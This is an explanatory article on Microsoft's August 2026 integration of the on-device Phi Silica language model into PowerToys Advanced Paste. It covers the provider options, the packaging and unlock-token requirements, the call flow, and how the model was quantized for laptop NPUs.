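# Phi Silica in Microsoft PowerToys

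## What did Microsoft add to PowerToys in August 2026?

In August 2026 Microsoft connected Advanced Paste, a clipboard tool in its free PowerToys suite for Windows, to Phi Silica, a language model that runs on the PC itself. Advanced Paste could already use an AI model to rewrite copied text before pasting, but users first had to set up an account with an online service or install separate software to run a model locally. On supported PCs, they no longer need to do either. Microsoft's *PowerToys 0.101 is here* (2026) describes the new option as local AI that needs no cloud endpoint (the address of an online service) or API key (the secret code that identifies a customer to that service). Thurrott's *PowerToys 0.101 Arrives With Window Hopper, Numerous Updates* reports that it needs no internet connection either, but this can only be true once the model is on the PC, and Microsoft's instructions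 include a download.

### PowerToys, Advanced Paste and Phi Silica

PowerToys is a collection of small tools that add features to Windows. According to WinFuture's *Update gestartet* (2026), a German news article, Microsoft first released such tools for Windows 95 and later restarted the project as open-source software for Windows 10 and 11. Neowin's *Closer Look*, a series of articles on PowerToys, counts more than 25 utilities. Their functions are largely unrelated. For example, TechSpot's download page lists FancyZones, which arranges windows in custom layouts; PowerRename, which renames files in batches; and Color Picker, which picks colors. Users can turn off the tools they don't need.

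Advanced Paste works on whatever the user last copied. According to Microsoft's official guide, *Advanced Paste tool for clipboard management*, it can paste that content as plain text, Markdown (a simple notation for formatting such as headings and lists) or JSON (a text format for exchanging data between programs), or save it as a file. It can also extract text from an image and convert audio and video to other formats. All of this happens on the PC and requires no language model.

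The AI feature is separate and optional. The user gives an instruction in ordinary words, and a language model carries it out on the copied text. The user can save an instruction as a custom action, with its own name and keyboard shortcut, to avoid retyping it. In Advanced Paste, the service or program that runs the model is called the provider. Phi Silica is a new entry in the list of providers.

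Phi Silica is Microsoft's small language model for Windows. A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and produces an answer one token at a time. The best-known models are very large and run in data centres. A small language model has a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fits on a personal device.

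Phi Silica runs on a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip or part of a chip designed to do the arithmetic of neural networks using little power. It works only on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's label for Windows machines whose NPU can do at least 40 trillion operations per second. In *KB5072642*, a support article for one of the model's updates, Microsoft calls Phi Silica its most powerful local language model tuned for the NPU and says it has many of the capabilities of large models. The article includes no measurements to support these claims.

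In August, a PowerToys utility became able to call Phi Silica, a model Microsoft had announced in 2024. Owners of Copilot+ PCs may well have already used the model without knowing its name. Windows Central's *Microsoft PowerToys will soon take full advantage of the same AI* lists two existing uses, Click to Do, a Windows feature that offers actions on the text and images on the screen, and the on-device rewriting of text in Word and Outlook.

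### The new option

To use Phi Silica, a person opens the Advanced Paste settings page, checks whether the model is available on the PC and downloads it if prompted. They can then select it as the provider for an action. Each action has its own provider, prompt and shortcut, so one person can use both local and online models. For example, they could use one shortcut to send routine corrections to Phi Silica and another to send harder rewriting to a larger online model.

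This finer control may also matter to people who don't use Phi Silica. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft brings its Phi Silica AI to PowerToys for Windows 11* lists prompts for each action, a choice of provider and additional custom actions alongside the new model. None of these three features requires an NPU. A user with two online providers can also assign them to different actions.

Microsoft's announcement also mentions a "coaching behavior" that users can customise, but doesn't explain it. Laute's post links to a pull request that does (a pull request is a proposed code change that other developers review before it is added to a project). *Advanced Paste additional customizations and PhiSilica provider*, by a contributor who goes by khmyznikov, proposes a built-in action for fixing spelling and grammar. With coaching on, the tool also has the model explain the mistakes and shows the explanation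 in the preview. In the proposal, coaching has its own keyboard shortcut, and users can replace the default prompts for both correction and coaching. These details come from an April 2026 draft, and Microsoft may have changed some of them before release.

Advanced Paste already had local AI options. The tool has supported several AI services since a redesign that Microsoft announced in *PowerToys 0.96 is here* (2025), and by August 2026 two of them, Foundry Local and Ollama, ran models on the user's own PC. Both require the user to install a program and configure a model in it. Phi Silica's main advantage over them is that it saves this effort, because the model comes through Windows and is kept up to date by Windows Update.

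The same release made two smaller changes to the AI feature. First, custom actions now work more reliably with OpenAI's models, whether people use them directly or through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some of these models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, but not all support the lowest level, "minimal", so Microsoft now lets the services use their own defaults. Second, a new setting hides the AI paste section, leaving only the ordinary conversions in the Advanced Paste window.

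### From draft to stable release

The work had been under way for months. On 1 April 2026, khmyznikov's pull request was still a draft, but it already touched 66 files and automated checks were running on it. Much of the work went into new packaging, a new installation procedure and new signing steps for Advanced Paste, because Windows lets only programs with a certain kind of package use Phi Silica.

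Users first got the feature in a preview, version 0.101.2211.0. Pureinfotech reported on it on 10 August 2026. The same preview added a setting for choosing between the default Stable update channel and an Insider channel for people who want to try unfinished versions.

Windows Central's report from this period said in its headline that PowerToys would use the model "soon", but its text said the model was already available in the latest preview. Both were true, because anyone willing to install a preview could try Phi Silica at once, while everyone else had to wait for the stable version. Mauro Huculak, who runs Pureinfotech, thought the addition was a natural fit for a tool that already manipulates text, but he advised waiting rather than putting a preview build on a PC that someone relies on every day. He was also unsure whether the model would be useful in practice or only sound useful.

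After a wait of about two weeks, Laute announced the stable release, PowerToys 0.101, on 25 August 2026 and linked to build 0.101.2362.0. A reader commented under the announcement that the installer was already on GitHub, the site where Microsoft publishes the code, but that neither the update check in PowerToys nor WinGet, the Windows command-line installer, showed the new version. Laute replied for Microsoft that the team was working through a problem with the rollout and hoped to reach more users within a couple of hours. Neither of them connected the delay to Phi Silica.

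### How much of PowerToys changed

Microsoft added Phi Silica as another provider in one utility, Advanced Paste. That is much narrower than Windows Central's headline, which described PowerToys as a whole taking "full advantage" of the AI in Copilot+ PCs, though the subheading specifies Advanced Paste.

Microsoft gave Phi Silica a small place in its announcement. The title lists three other things: Window Hopper, a new utility that switches between the windows of a single app; the Insider updates; and a compact mode for Command Palette, a search box for launching apps and commands. Phi Silica appears in one clause of the opening paragraph and in a short section between linked brightness controls for several monitors and a search function for the Shortcut Guide. The many other changes involve accented letters, mouse effects, window borders and similar features.

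A few other additions in 0.101 may involve machine learning. ZoomIt, the suite's tool for presentations and screen recording, gained background blur for the webcam and noise cancellation for the microphone, which are often done with neural networks. But these features don't rewrite text, and Microsoft mentions Phi Silica only in connection with Advanced Paste.

Pureinfotech notes that the PC's hardware must be capable of running Phi Silica, so installing PowerToys 0.101 does not make the model available on an ordinary PC. On those machines, the other providers and the conversions that need no AI work as before. Even on a Copilot+ PC, an action uses Phi Silica only if the user has selected it as the provider.

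### The position in December 2026

Microsoft has since released a larger version and two smaller updates to it. The published accounts of these releases include no changes to the Phi Silica option.

PowerToys 0.102 came out on 21 October 2026. *PowerToys 0.102 is here* (Laute, 2026) lists two new mouse utilities first, followed by additions to Command Palette and ZoomIt and a set of command-line tools. One of these tools lets a user or a script run built-in and saved Advanced Paste actions without opening the Advanced Paste window, according to the release notes reproduced by TechSpot. The text can come from a file, another program or the clipboard, and AI actions use the providers configured in the user's settings. An action assigned to Phi Silica should therefore also work from a script, which would let someone run a folder of short texts through the local model. This is an inference, since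 the notes do not name Phi Silica. The other Advanced Paste entries are fixes, including one for a crash when converting certain web content to plain text.

The same release also brought on-device AI to a second utility. ZoomIt can now work offline to transcribe what a person says while taking a screenshot. Speech recognition is a different task from rewriting text, and the release notes do not connect this feature with Phi Silica.

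A minor update on 6 November, 0.102.3101.0, addressed connection problems in Mouse Without Borders, which controls several PCs with one mouse and keyboard, and the handling of some file types in File Explorer. WinFuture reported the next stable version, 0.102.3290.0, on 1 December. Anyone who turns on "Paste with AI" now sees a notice about AI compliance, meant to help people who have to label text as AI-generated. WinFuture doesn't tie the notice to a particular provider, so it presumably appears for Phi Silica users too. The update also masks sensitive settings and identifiers in PowerToys diagnostic reports, which makes the reports safer to share, and leaves the original files on the PC unchanged.

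## What could Advanced Paste do with AI before?

Before August 2026, Advanced Paste could use an AI model to translate, summarise and rewrite copied text, and from November 2025 that model could run on the user's own PC. The tool also had, and still has, a larger set of conversions that need no language model. The AI features and these conversions are easy to confuse because they share a window, which opens with Windows+Shift+V.

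### Conversions without a language model

The text conversions follow fixed rules, so the same input should always give the same output. Microsoft's guide gives the example of a short message in XML, a format that puts each piece of data between named tags. Paste as JSON keeps the message's names and values and changes only the notation around them, so `<to>Mr. Smith</to>` becomes `"to": "Mr. Smith"`. Paste as Markdown works in a similar way, turning `<b>Paste</b>`, the web's notation for bold type, into `**Paste**`.

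Other conversions produce files. Someone who copies part of a web page can paste it into a folder as an .html file that keeps the links, formatting and images. The tool can also save copied text as a .txt file or a copied image as a .png file. It can extract a video's sound as an .mp3 file or convert the video to the widely supported .mp4 format. It keeps the original quality settings where it can, along with details such as the title and album. Media conversion can take a while, so the window shows its progress and has a cancel button.

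Advanced Paste extracts text from images with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies the letters in a picture. Microsoft's guide describes the other conversions as using no AI, but describes this one only as local OCR. Many OCR programs use neural networks, so "no AI" might be too strong here. Still, the user gives no instruction and no language model composes the result.

According to Neowin, a new installation of PowerToys turns on Advanced Paste with only its offline functions active. Anyone who wants the AI feature has to enable it and add a provider.

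### Paste with AI

Paste with AI handles changes that are hard to reduce to fixed rules, such as translation. *How to Manipulate Clipboard With AI in PowerToys* (Brychczynski, 2025) demonstrates this with a paragraph in Polish. The user copies the paragraph, opens Advanced Paste in a text editor, and types an instruction to translate it into English. The tool sends both to the model and pastes the translation, with an optional preview for the user to approve first.

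Microsoft also suggests summarising a long text, turning a casual message into a professional email, or generating code from a description. In one sample, a model rewrites a two-sentence notice about Advanced Paste in the style of Mark Twain. The result is four sentences long and adds an opening question and a closing sales pitch. Such changes are harmless in a joke, but a model could also add or omit something when summarising a contract. Microsoft advises users to review the output carefully before using it.

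The instruction also has to be complete. Brychczynski shows that "Translate" without a target language produces an error message. The JSON and Markdown conversions avoid this problem because each command already specifies the output format.

### From an OpenAI key to a choice of providers

Microsoft introduced Advanced Paste in PowerToys 0.81 in 2024. It replaced an older utility, Paste as Plain Text, and kept its single function (Kaelin, 2024, *Microsoft PowerToys*). From the start, it included an AI feature that let users describe in natural language what they wanted done to copied text, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft sprinkles some AI magic onto PowerToys v0.81.0*. At first, the feature worked only with OpenAI's models and required an API key. Windows Central's *Calling this new AI PowerToys feature 'advanced' doesn't do it justice* noted that the plain text, Markdown and JSON conversions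 needed neither a key nor OpenAI credits.

The user had to create a key on OpenAI's developer site, copy it immediately because the site would not show it again, and paste it into the PowerToys settings. OpenAI billed by the token, and anyone else who obtained the key could run up charges on the account. A user without credits would see an error about an exceeded quota.

For occasional use, the effort was probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Brychczynski reported in October 2025 that OpenAI gave free tokens to customers who agreed to share their inputs and outputs to improve its models. With Advanced Paste, those inputs would include whatever was on the clipboard. The allowance was up to 250,000 tokens a day across larger models and 2.5 million across smaller ones. Translating a 500-word page takes roughly 1,500 tokens, including both the original and the translation, so even the smaller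 allowance would cover more than a hundred pages a day. Reasoning tokens would reduce that number.

In December 2024 Microsoft added Paste with Advanced AI, which can carry out several actions in a row from one instruction. It uses Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software kit for building AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal). Microsoft's *Unwrap some Semantic Kernel (Power)Toys this holiday season* (2024) explains that the kit links Advanced Paste's existing actions in response to a request in ordinary language. Janea Systems, the company Brychczynski writes for, did the integration.

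Suppose the clipboard holds a picture of some text and the user asks for a French translation saved as a .txt file. The request does not mention extracting the text, so the model has to work out that this comes first. The chain then has three steps:

1. OCR extracts the text from the picture.
2. The language model translates the text into French.
3. Advanced Paste saves the translation as a file.

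Only the second step is a language task. The first and third are conversions the tool could already do separately. Brychczynski tried a similar chain on a Polish poster with the instruction "Extract, translate to English, paste to disk" and got a file containing the English text. Microsoft proposed more ambitious uses, such as turning a photo of handwritten meeting notes into bullet points, but did not report how well they worked.

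OpenAI was the only provider until Microsoft released PowerToys 0.96 in November 2025. The release notes, reproduced in Windows Central's *PowerToys breaks free from OpenAI limits*, list Azure OpenAI, Google Gemini and Mistral as new online providers, and Foundry Local and Ollama as new on-device ones. Microsoft's guide also lists Azure AI Inference, an online service that hosts models from various developers. Users could set up several providers and switch between them from a menu in the Advanced Paste window.

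### Local models before Phi Silica

When news of Phi Silica in Advanced Paste appeared in August 2026, users had already been able to run local models in the tool for nine months. Windows Central's article makes this clear, but its subheading, which said the tool was "getting on-device AI integration", could suggest that Phi Silica was the first local AI there. So could Microsoft's section heading, "Advanced Paste brings local AI to custom actions". Slashdot's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Copy and Paste Can Now Use On-Device AI*, which passed on a report by The Verge, was about version 0.96, though its headline would have fitted the Phi Silica news almost as well.

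Advanced Paste could also already run models on the NPU. All Things How's *PowerToys Advanced Paste brings hybrid on‑device and cloud AI to Windows* explains that Foundry Local uses the NPU where one is available. The Verge's report says the same of Ollama, but this is doubtful because Ollama has mainly run models on a PC's graphics chip or main processor.

Foundry Local, from Microsoft, and Ollama, an open-source program, are both runtimes. A runtime loads a language model into memory and answers requests from other programs on the same PC. It does not come with one fixed model, so the user has to choose one, and setting up either program for Advanced Paste takes three steps:

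1. Install the runtime.
2. Choose a model from its catalogue and download it. The file is often several gigabytes.
3. Choose "Add model" in the Advanced Paste settings, select Foundry Local or Ollama, and enter the model's name or location.

After that, Paste with AI passes the copied text and the instruction to the runtime instead of an online service. The user needs no key and pays no usage fee. The first step may be shorter for Foundry Local. Microsoft's Advanced Paste guide tells users to install it, but a Microsoft developer page describes its command-line tool as shipping on every Windows device.

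The second step is likely to be the hardest for a newcomer. Ollama's catalogue includes models from Meta's Llama family and from Mistral. Larger models usually write better, but they need more memory and take longer to answer, so the choice depends on the PC as well as the task. Experienced users benefit from having this choice, because they can pick a model that is strong in a particular language or in programming and replace it when a better one appears.

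With Phi Silica, users don't have to choose a model or set one up, because Windows features and applications share a single model, according to Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components*.

### Four ways to run an AI paste

| | Online provider | Foundry Local | Ollama | Phi Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Set-up** | Create an account and enter an API key; some services also need an endpoint address | Install the runtime, download a model and add it in settings | Install the runtime, download a model and add it in settings | Check availability in settings and download the model if prompted |
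| **Cost** | Often a charge for usage | No usage charge | No usage charge | No usage charge |
| **Hardware** | Any PC that runs PowerToys, with an internet connection | A PC with enough memory for the chosen model; an NPU is optional | A PC with enough memory for the chosen model | A Copilot+ PC |
| **Choice of model** | Any suitable model the service offers | Models in the Foundry Local catalogue | Models in the Ollama catalogue, including Llama and Mistral versions | Phi Silica only |
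| **Does the text leave the PC?** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Chained actions** | With OpenAI only | No | No | None documented |

Chaining is the clearest difference in function. In its guide, Microsoft limits Semantic Kernel chaining to OpenAI, which it lists separately from Azure OpenAI, so OpenAI's models may not support chaining through Azure. The guide's list of providers predates Phi Silica, but neither Microsoft's announcement of the new provider nor khmyznikov's draft code mentions chaining for it, so the safest assumption is that Phi Silica doesn't support it.

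Users of local models can still do the same work by hand. To translate a picture of text, they can extract the text with OCR, copy the result, translate it with Paste with AI, and then copy the translation and paste it as a file. This is tedious for someone who does it every day. Chaining makes no difference to people who mostly correct or shorten text already on the clipboard.

Phi Silica's convenience could matter a good deal, because few people who want a paragraph tidied up will install a runtime and compare models first. A possible drawback is that it updates automatically, so a saved prompt that works well with one version may give different results with the next. A model in Ollama or Foundry Local generally stays the same until the user replaces it.

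The loss of choice matters most when the model does a task badly. An Ollama user can try another model and keep everything on the PC, but a Phi Silica user can only reword the prompt or set up one of the older providers. Since each action can have its own provider, they need another one only for the tasks that Phi Silica handles poorly.

The hardware requirement is more restrictive because changing settings can't get around it. People without a Copilot+ PC therefore still have Foundry Local and Ollama as their local options. In khmyznikov's draft, people who try to select Phi Silica on an unsupported machine see a message suggesting Foundry Local instead.

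## How does a paste request reach the model and come back?

Advanced Paste passes the copied text and an instruction to Windows, Windows runs Phi Silica on them, and Advanced Paste pastes the answer. This works like any other AI paste for the user, but Microsoft had to change how it packages, installs and starts Advanced Paste to support it.

The most detailed account of the design is khmyznikov's draft pull request #46727. Microsoft linked to the pull request when it released the feature, so some version of this design shipped.

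### From the shortcut to the pasted text

Suppose a user often has to turn hasty notes into presentable messages. They have saved a custom action with the prompt "Rewrite this as a polite message to a colleague. Keep all names and times." They have also chosen Phi Silica as its provider and given it a keyboard shortcut. Now they have typed "hi tom cant do thurs, fri at 10 instead? also need the budget file". The request goes through five steps:

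1. The user copies the text and presses the shortcut. They don't have to open the Advanced Paste window first.
2. Advanced Paste reads the text from the clipboard and looks up the action's prompt and provider.
3. Advanced Paste joins the prompt to the text and passes both to the Windows AI APIs, the programming interfaces through which apps call the models Microsoft supplies with Windows.
4. Phi Silica writes a new version of the message on the NPU, and Windows returns it to Advanced Paste.
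5. Advanced Paste pastes the new version. If the user has turned on the preview for custom formats, it shows the text first and waits for approval.

With an online provider, Advanced Paste would instead send the prompt, the text and the user's API key over the internet. The rest of the path would be the same. In the draft, the Phi Silica code is a separate component that fits into the same place as the code for the other providers.

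A program can join the prompt to the user's text simply by putting the prompt first. Microsoft's *教程:使用 Phi Silica 和 WinUI 3 创建聊天应用*, a Chinese-language tutorial for building a small chat app, includes a Rewrite option that puts "Rewrite the following text to be clearer and more professional" in front of whatever the user typed. A developer's example in Strathweb's *Using Phi Silica in Windows App SDK on a Copilot Plus PC* has a longer fixed prompt. It contains instructions for sorting descriptions of symptoms into categories such as "doctor_required", followed by two worked examples and then the user's description. In both cases the model receives one continuous piece of text. Advanced Paste probably does something similar, though the draft also lets an action have its own system prompt, a standing instruction that a program sends along with the user's request.

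Microsoft's *Get started with Phi Silica* explains how a program calls the model through Windows. The program first checks that the model is ready, then creates a `LanguageModel` object to represent it in code. It submits the prompt through `GenerateResponseAsync`, which is asynchronous, meaning the program can keep responding to the user while it waits. The function returns the complete answer, which suits a paste tool better than a stream of single words.

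The result also includes a status, because a request can fail. Strathweb's code handles several kinds of failure: a content filter can block the prompt or the answer, Windows can refuse the request on policy grounds, or the prompt can exceed the model's context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The saved prompt and the copied text both count towards that limit, so a long saved prompt leaves less room for the text. A program has to report these failures clearly, because otherwise the user will press a shortcut and see nothing happen.

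Windows also offers ready-made functions for summarising text, rewriting it and turning it into a table. According to the summary of changes in the draft, Advanced Paste uses the general `LanguageModel` interface, which accepts any instruction. This suits custom actions because users write their own prompts and may want something the ready-made functions don't cover.

### Setting up the model

The user normally sets up the model only once. The Advanced Paste settings page checks whether the model is available using a readiness state that Windows provides. In khmyznikov's draft, Advanced Paste reduces this state to three labels.

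| Label in the draft | State reported by Windows | Meaning | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not supported** | `NotSupportedOnCurrentSystem` | The PC can't run the model because of its hardware, drivers, Windows version or a policy setting | Check for Windows and driver updates, or use another provider |
| **Not ready** | `NotReady` (`EnsureNeeded` in some code samples) | The PC can run the model, but Windows still has to download or prepare it | Download the model |
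| **Available** | `Ready` | The model is on the PC and ready to use | Select Phi Silica for an action |

If the model isn't ready, an app can request that Windows install it. Microsoft advises developers to get the user's consent first and to explain how large the download is. Windows then installs the model in the background, and the user can follow progress on the Windows Update page. According to Microsoft's chat-app tutorial, this may take a few minutes and needs an internet connection. Windows features and apps share one copy of Phi Silica, so some PCs will already have it.

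Microsoft seems to have made the model easier to download before the release. In the April draft, the settings page directed users to look for the download in Windows Update if their model wasn't ready. In its August announcement, Microsoft tells them to download the model when the settings page prompts them.

The model can also stop being ready. Microsoft's *AIFeatureReadyState Enum*, the reference page for these states, lists disk cleaning as one possible cause. A custom action that worked last week could then fail until Windows reinstalls the model, so developers have to check the state before they call the model, even if an earlier call succeeded.

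The reference page also lists states that the draft's three labels leave out, including one for when someone has removed or disabled the model. Version 2.0 of the Windows App SDK, Microsoft's toolkit for building Windows apps, adds others for incompatible hardware, an unsuitable version of Windows, and an app that hasn't declared that it uses the system's AI models. A program could use these states to tell the user exactly what to fix. The draft's code treated every state other than "not supported" and "not ready" as available, so it would have shown a model as available even after the user had removed it. Microsoft may have corrected this before August.

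### Package identity and MSIX

Windows restricts which programs may call Phi Silica. According to Microsoft's *Windows AI Samples*, every app that uses the Windows AI APIs must have package identity. Adding Phi Silica to Advanced Paste therefore took much more work than adding an online service, which mainly requires code that sends requests to a new address.

Package identity is a record in Windows of which app a running program belongs to and who published it. It has been available to apps since Windows 8, according to Microsoft's *What's a PFN?* (2026), but many traditional desktop programs don't have it. Their installers just copy files into a folder, so Windows can't reliably identify which app is making a request. With package identity, Windows can grant access to one app and refuse it to another.

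Developers usually give an app this identity by distributing it as an MSIX, Microsoft's package format for Windows apps. An MSIX contains the program's files and a manifest, which describes the app and lists the protected features it uses. An app that calls Phi Silica must list a capability named `systemAIModels`. If the identity or the capability is missing, Windows can refuse the call with an access error, according to Microsoft's *Windows AI API troubleshooting*. Microsoft's chat-app tutorial warns that Windows also silently ignores the capability if the minimum Windows version in the manifest is too old.

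Before the change, the PowerToys installer copied Advanced Paste to the PC as loose files. In the draft, PowerToys keeps its conventional installer, but that installer delivers Advanced Paste as an MSIX package and registers it with Windows. The uninstaller removes the registration. The build process also has to unpack the MSIX, sign the programs inside it, then repack and sign the MSIX itself. Signatures let Windows verify who published the files and that nobody has altered them since.

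An app can get package identity from a full MSIX that contains its files or from a small package that points to files stored elsewhere. PowerToys already had the small kind, but khmyznikov built a full MSIX for Advanced Paste, possibly because of where PowerToys is installed. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting page, self-contained apps, which carry their own copy of the Windows App SDK, can't run from under `C:\Users`. In the draft, Advanced Paste is self-contained, and WinFuture mentions a per-user installer for PowerToys, which would normally put its files there. Windows usually stores the contents of an MSIX outside `C:\Users`, so a full package should avoid the problem.

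The draft also changes how PowerToys starts Advanced Paste. PowerToys now uses a protocol, a type of address that Windows associates with an app, much as a `mailto:` link opens an email program. Windows then starts the registered package, and the program runs with the package's identity. If PowerToys can't find the MSIX, it starts the program file directly. The ordinary conversions should still work then, but Phi Silica probably wouldn't, because the program would have no package identity.

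This part of the change affected everyone who uses Advanced Paste, including people who only paste plain text on a PC without an NPU. GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool that reviewed the draft, found that if the MSIX was present but Windows failed to register it, PowerToys would still try to start Advanced Paste through the protocol. That attempt would fail, and the draft had no fallback for this case, so a packaging error could have stopped the whole utility from opening. Such risks may help explain why the new provider took months to reach users.

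### The unlock token

An app needs more than package identity to call Phi Silica, because the model is also a Limited Access Feature. This is Microsoft's term for Windows features that developers may use only with special authorisation or a token. A developer fills in a request form, and Microsoft emails back a token, which is a short string of characters, and a sentence stating that the developer has registered their use of the feature and agrees to the terms. The app has to present both to Windows before it calls the model, or Windows denies access.

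Both work only for one package family name, a short identifier that Windows derives from the app's name and its publisher. A token copied into a different app therefore doesn't work, and an app without package identity can't use one, so Advanced Paste needed its new packaging first.

Unlike an API key, the token is the developer's responsibility, so Advanced Paste users don't have to request it, enter it or pay for it. In the draft, a small helper component presents the token to Windows while the program is running.

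The arrangement is slightly awkward for an open-source project. Microsoft warns developers not to put their tokens in public code, but the automated review of the draft found hard-coded values in the file for these credentials. Exposing them would do limited harm because other apps can't use them. However, anyone who publishes a modified version of PowerToys under their own name would presumably need a token from Microsoft for the Phi Silica option to work, even though the rest of the code is free to reuse.

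Developers can avoid the token by using experimental releases of the Windows App SDK, which Microsoft recommends to people who have trouble with Limited Access Features. But Microsoft doesn't support experimental features in finished products, so this wouldn't have been a good solution for a stable release of PowerToys.

### How the settings page gets the model's status

PowerToys Settings and Advanced Paste are separate programs. In the draft, Advanced Paste has the package identity and the token, while khmyznikov removes Settings from the older package that gave some PowerToys programs an identity. Settings therefore has to get Phi Silica's status from Advanced Paste.

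The two programs communicate through a named pipe, a channel that lets programs on the same PC exchange data. One program creates the pipe under an agreed name, and the other connects to it. When Advanced Paste starts, it unlocks the feature, reads the model's state from Windows and converts that state to one of the three labels. When the user selects Phi Silica in Settings, the page shows a message that it is checking availability, reads the label through the pipe and shows the result.

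In the draft, Advanced Paste ran this check only once, at startup. Copilot's review noted that after a user downloaded the model, Settings would still show it as not ready until Advanced Paste restarted, and suggested checking again each time Settings connects. Microsoft had good reason to fix this before adding a download prompt to the settings page. If the released version shows an outdated status, restarting PowerToys is a sensible first step.

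The draft also reported any error during the check as "not supported". Users would then see a message that Phi Silica requires a Copilot+ PC, even if they owned one and the real problem was a failed installation or a rejected token. Owners of Copilot+ PCs can check whether Phi Silica works outside PowerToys. The AI Components page in Windows settings lists the models on the PC, and AI Dev Gallery, a free Microsoft app, lets them send Phi Silica a prompt. If they get a response there, the problem is probably in PowerToys.

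### Fix Spelling and Grammar

Custom actions require the user to write a prompt. khmyznikov's draft adds a built-in action, Fix Spelling and Grammar, that includes its own prompt. If the user copies "Their sending the report tomorow" and runs the action, the model should return "They're sending the report tomorrow", which Advanced Paste can paste in place of the original.

In this example, coaching might point out that "their" shows possession while "they're" is short for "they are", and that "tomorrow" has two r's. The preview shows the explanation separately from the corrected text, so it shouldn't end up in the user's document. People who want to improve their writing or are working in a second language may find this more useful than a correction alone. Others can leave coaching off, or use its separate shortcut only when they want to know what was wrong.

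Correction and coaching have separate prompts, and the draft describes a separate process for generating the explanation. This suggests that Advanced Paste sends the model two requests, one for the corrected text and one for the explanation. If so, coaching takes noticeably longer, because the explanation is often longer than the sentence it explains. The model could also correct a mistake without mentioning it, or explain a rule unrelated to the change it made, so it is worth checking the explanation against the correction, particularly with a small model.

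In the draft, the user can choose any configured provider for Fix Spelling and Grammar, so someone without a Copilot+ PC could run it with Ollama or an online service instead of Phi Silica. The draft also expands what its summary calls "auto-copy-selection behavior". This probably means that Advanced Paste can automatically copy the selected text for more of its shortcuts, so the user wouldn't have to press Ctrl+C first.

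### Prompts and providers for each action

Before this change, users could only switch providers for all of Paste with AI at once. The draft adds a default provider, which Settings marks with a badge, and lets each action override it. Someone could make an online model the default and assign Phi Silica only to Fix Spelling and Grammar. If they later changed the default, that action should still use Phi Silica.

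To support this, khmyznikov changed Advanced Paste's settings so that each custom action can record which provider it uses. When the action runs, Advanced Paste looks up that provider and, if it is an online service, retrieves its API key. Previously, Advanced Paste needed only the key for the user's active provider.

Prompts can differ between actions too. A user could rewrite the correction prompt to require British spelling, or the coaching prompt to request explanations in Polish. They can also save two versions of a custom action for different models. A large online model may cope with a single prompt that asks it to shorten a message, make it friendlier and translate it. With Phi Silica, it may be better to save a separate action with a short prompt for each change.

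## How was a language model made to fit a laptop's NPU?

Microsoft started with a model of 3.8 billion parameters, stored most of them in 4 bits each instead of 16, and rearranged the calculations to suit the NPU. The parameters would fill about 7.6 GB at 16 bits, a large part of a laptop's memory, but need only about 1.9 GB at 4 bits. Storing numbers in so few bits makes a model less accurate, so much of the work went into limiting the loss of accuracy.

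Microsoft's technical post *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (6 December 2024) is the fullest account. It covers the version for the first Copilot+ PCs, which had Qualcomm's Snapdragon X processors. Microsoft has since updated the model, so the design described below is partly out of date.

### Phi Silica's origin and size

Phi Silica derives from Phi-3.5-mini, one of Microsoft's Phi models. Microsoft tries to make these models capable for their size by choosing their training text carefully. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this text as a mix of heavily filtered web pages and material generated by other language models. The filter removes details such as the result of a particular football match, to leave more of a small model's capacity for reasoning.

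Microsoft's official model description, *Phi-3.5-mini instruct (128k)*, lists that model's size as 3.8 billion parameters. VentureBeat's *Microsoft introduces Phi Silica*, which covered the announcement in May 2024, gave a lower figure of 3.3 billion for Phi Silica.

The two figures probably describe different models. Phi-3.5-mini came out on 16 August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Phi-3.5-mini*, so Microsoft can't have used the finished version three months earlier. A different way of counting is less likely to explain the gap. Some counts leave out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, but in a model of this design those tables hold only about 0.2 billion parameters, and the two figures differ by 0.5 billion. Microsoft's December post gives no count for Phi Silica itself, so the calculations here use 3.8 billion.

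Microsoft also modified Phi-3.5-mini before compressing it. The post calls the modified model a "Cyber-EO compliant derivative", probably a reference to a US executive order on cybersecurity, but doesn't list the changes.

### How the model produces an answer

Phi Silica is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Phi-3-mini, the predecessor of Phi-3.5-mini, the vector has 3,072 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer multiplies it by several weight matrices, large tables that hold most of the model's parameters. After the last layer, a component called the language model head scores each of the 32,064 tokens in the vocabulary, and the program chooses a likely one.

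The layers do most of the arithmetic, so Microsoft moved them to the NPU. It left the embedding table and the language model head on the CPU, the PC's main processor, along with the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

Every layer also has an attention step, which lets each token use information from earlier tokens. The layer calculates a key and a value for each token. When a new token arrives, the layer compares it with all the earlier keys and mixes in more of the values whose keys match it more closely. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the program saves them in a KV cache instead of calculating them again.

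Microsoft divides the model's work into two phases. In the first, context processing, the model processes the prompt, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. This phase needs a lot of arithmetic, and the NPU can work on many tokens at once because the whole prompt is available from the start.

In token iteration, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. This stage takes less arithmetic, but the PC has to read nearly all the weights from memory for every token. A 100-token answer requires reading about 760 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 190 GB at 4 bits, so storing the weights in fewer bits makes the model faster as well as smaller.

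VentureBeat reported that the version of Phi Silica announced in May 2024 would run token iteration on the CPU. By December, token iteration ran mainly on the NPU, which uses less power.

### Why outliers spoil rounding

Quantization rounds precise numbers to a coarse scale. Four bits can represent 16 values. A common method uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from -7 to 7, and stores one step size for each group of numbers. Multiplying a stored whole number by the step size gives an approximation of the original. The step size is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7, so that every number in the group fits on the scale.

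This works badly when a group contains an outlier, a number much larger than the others. For the vector (8, 0.5, -0.5, 0), the step is 8/7, or about 1.14. The 8 is exactly seven steps, but 0.5 and -0.5 are less than half a step from zero, so they round to zero. The result is (8, 0, 0, 0). Its squared error, the sum of the squared differences from the original, is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

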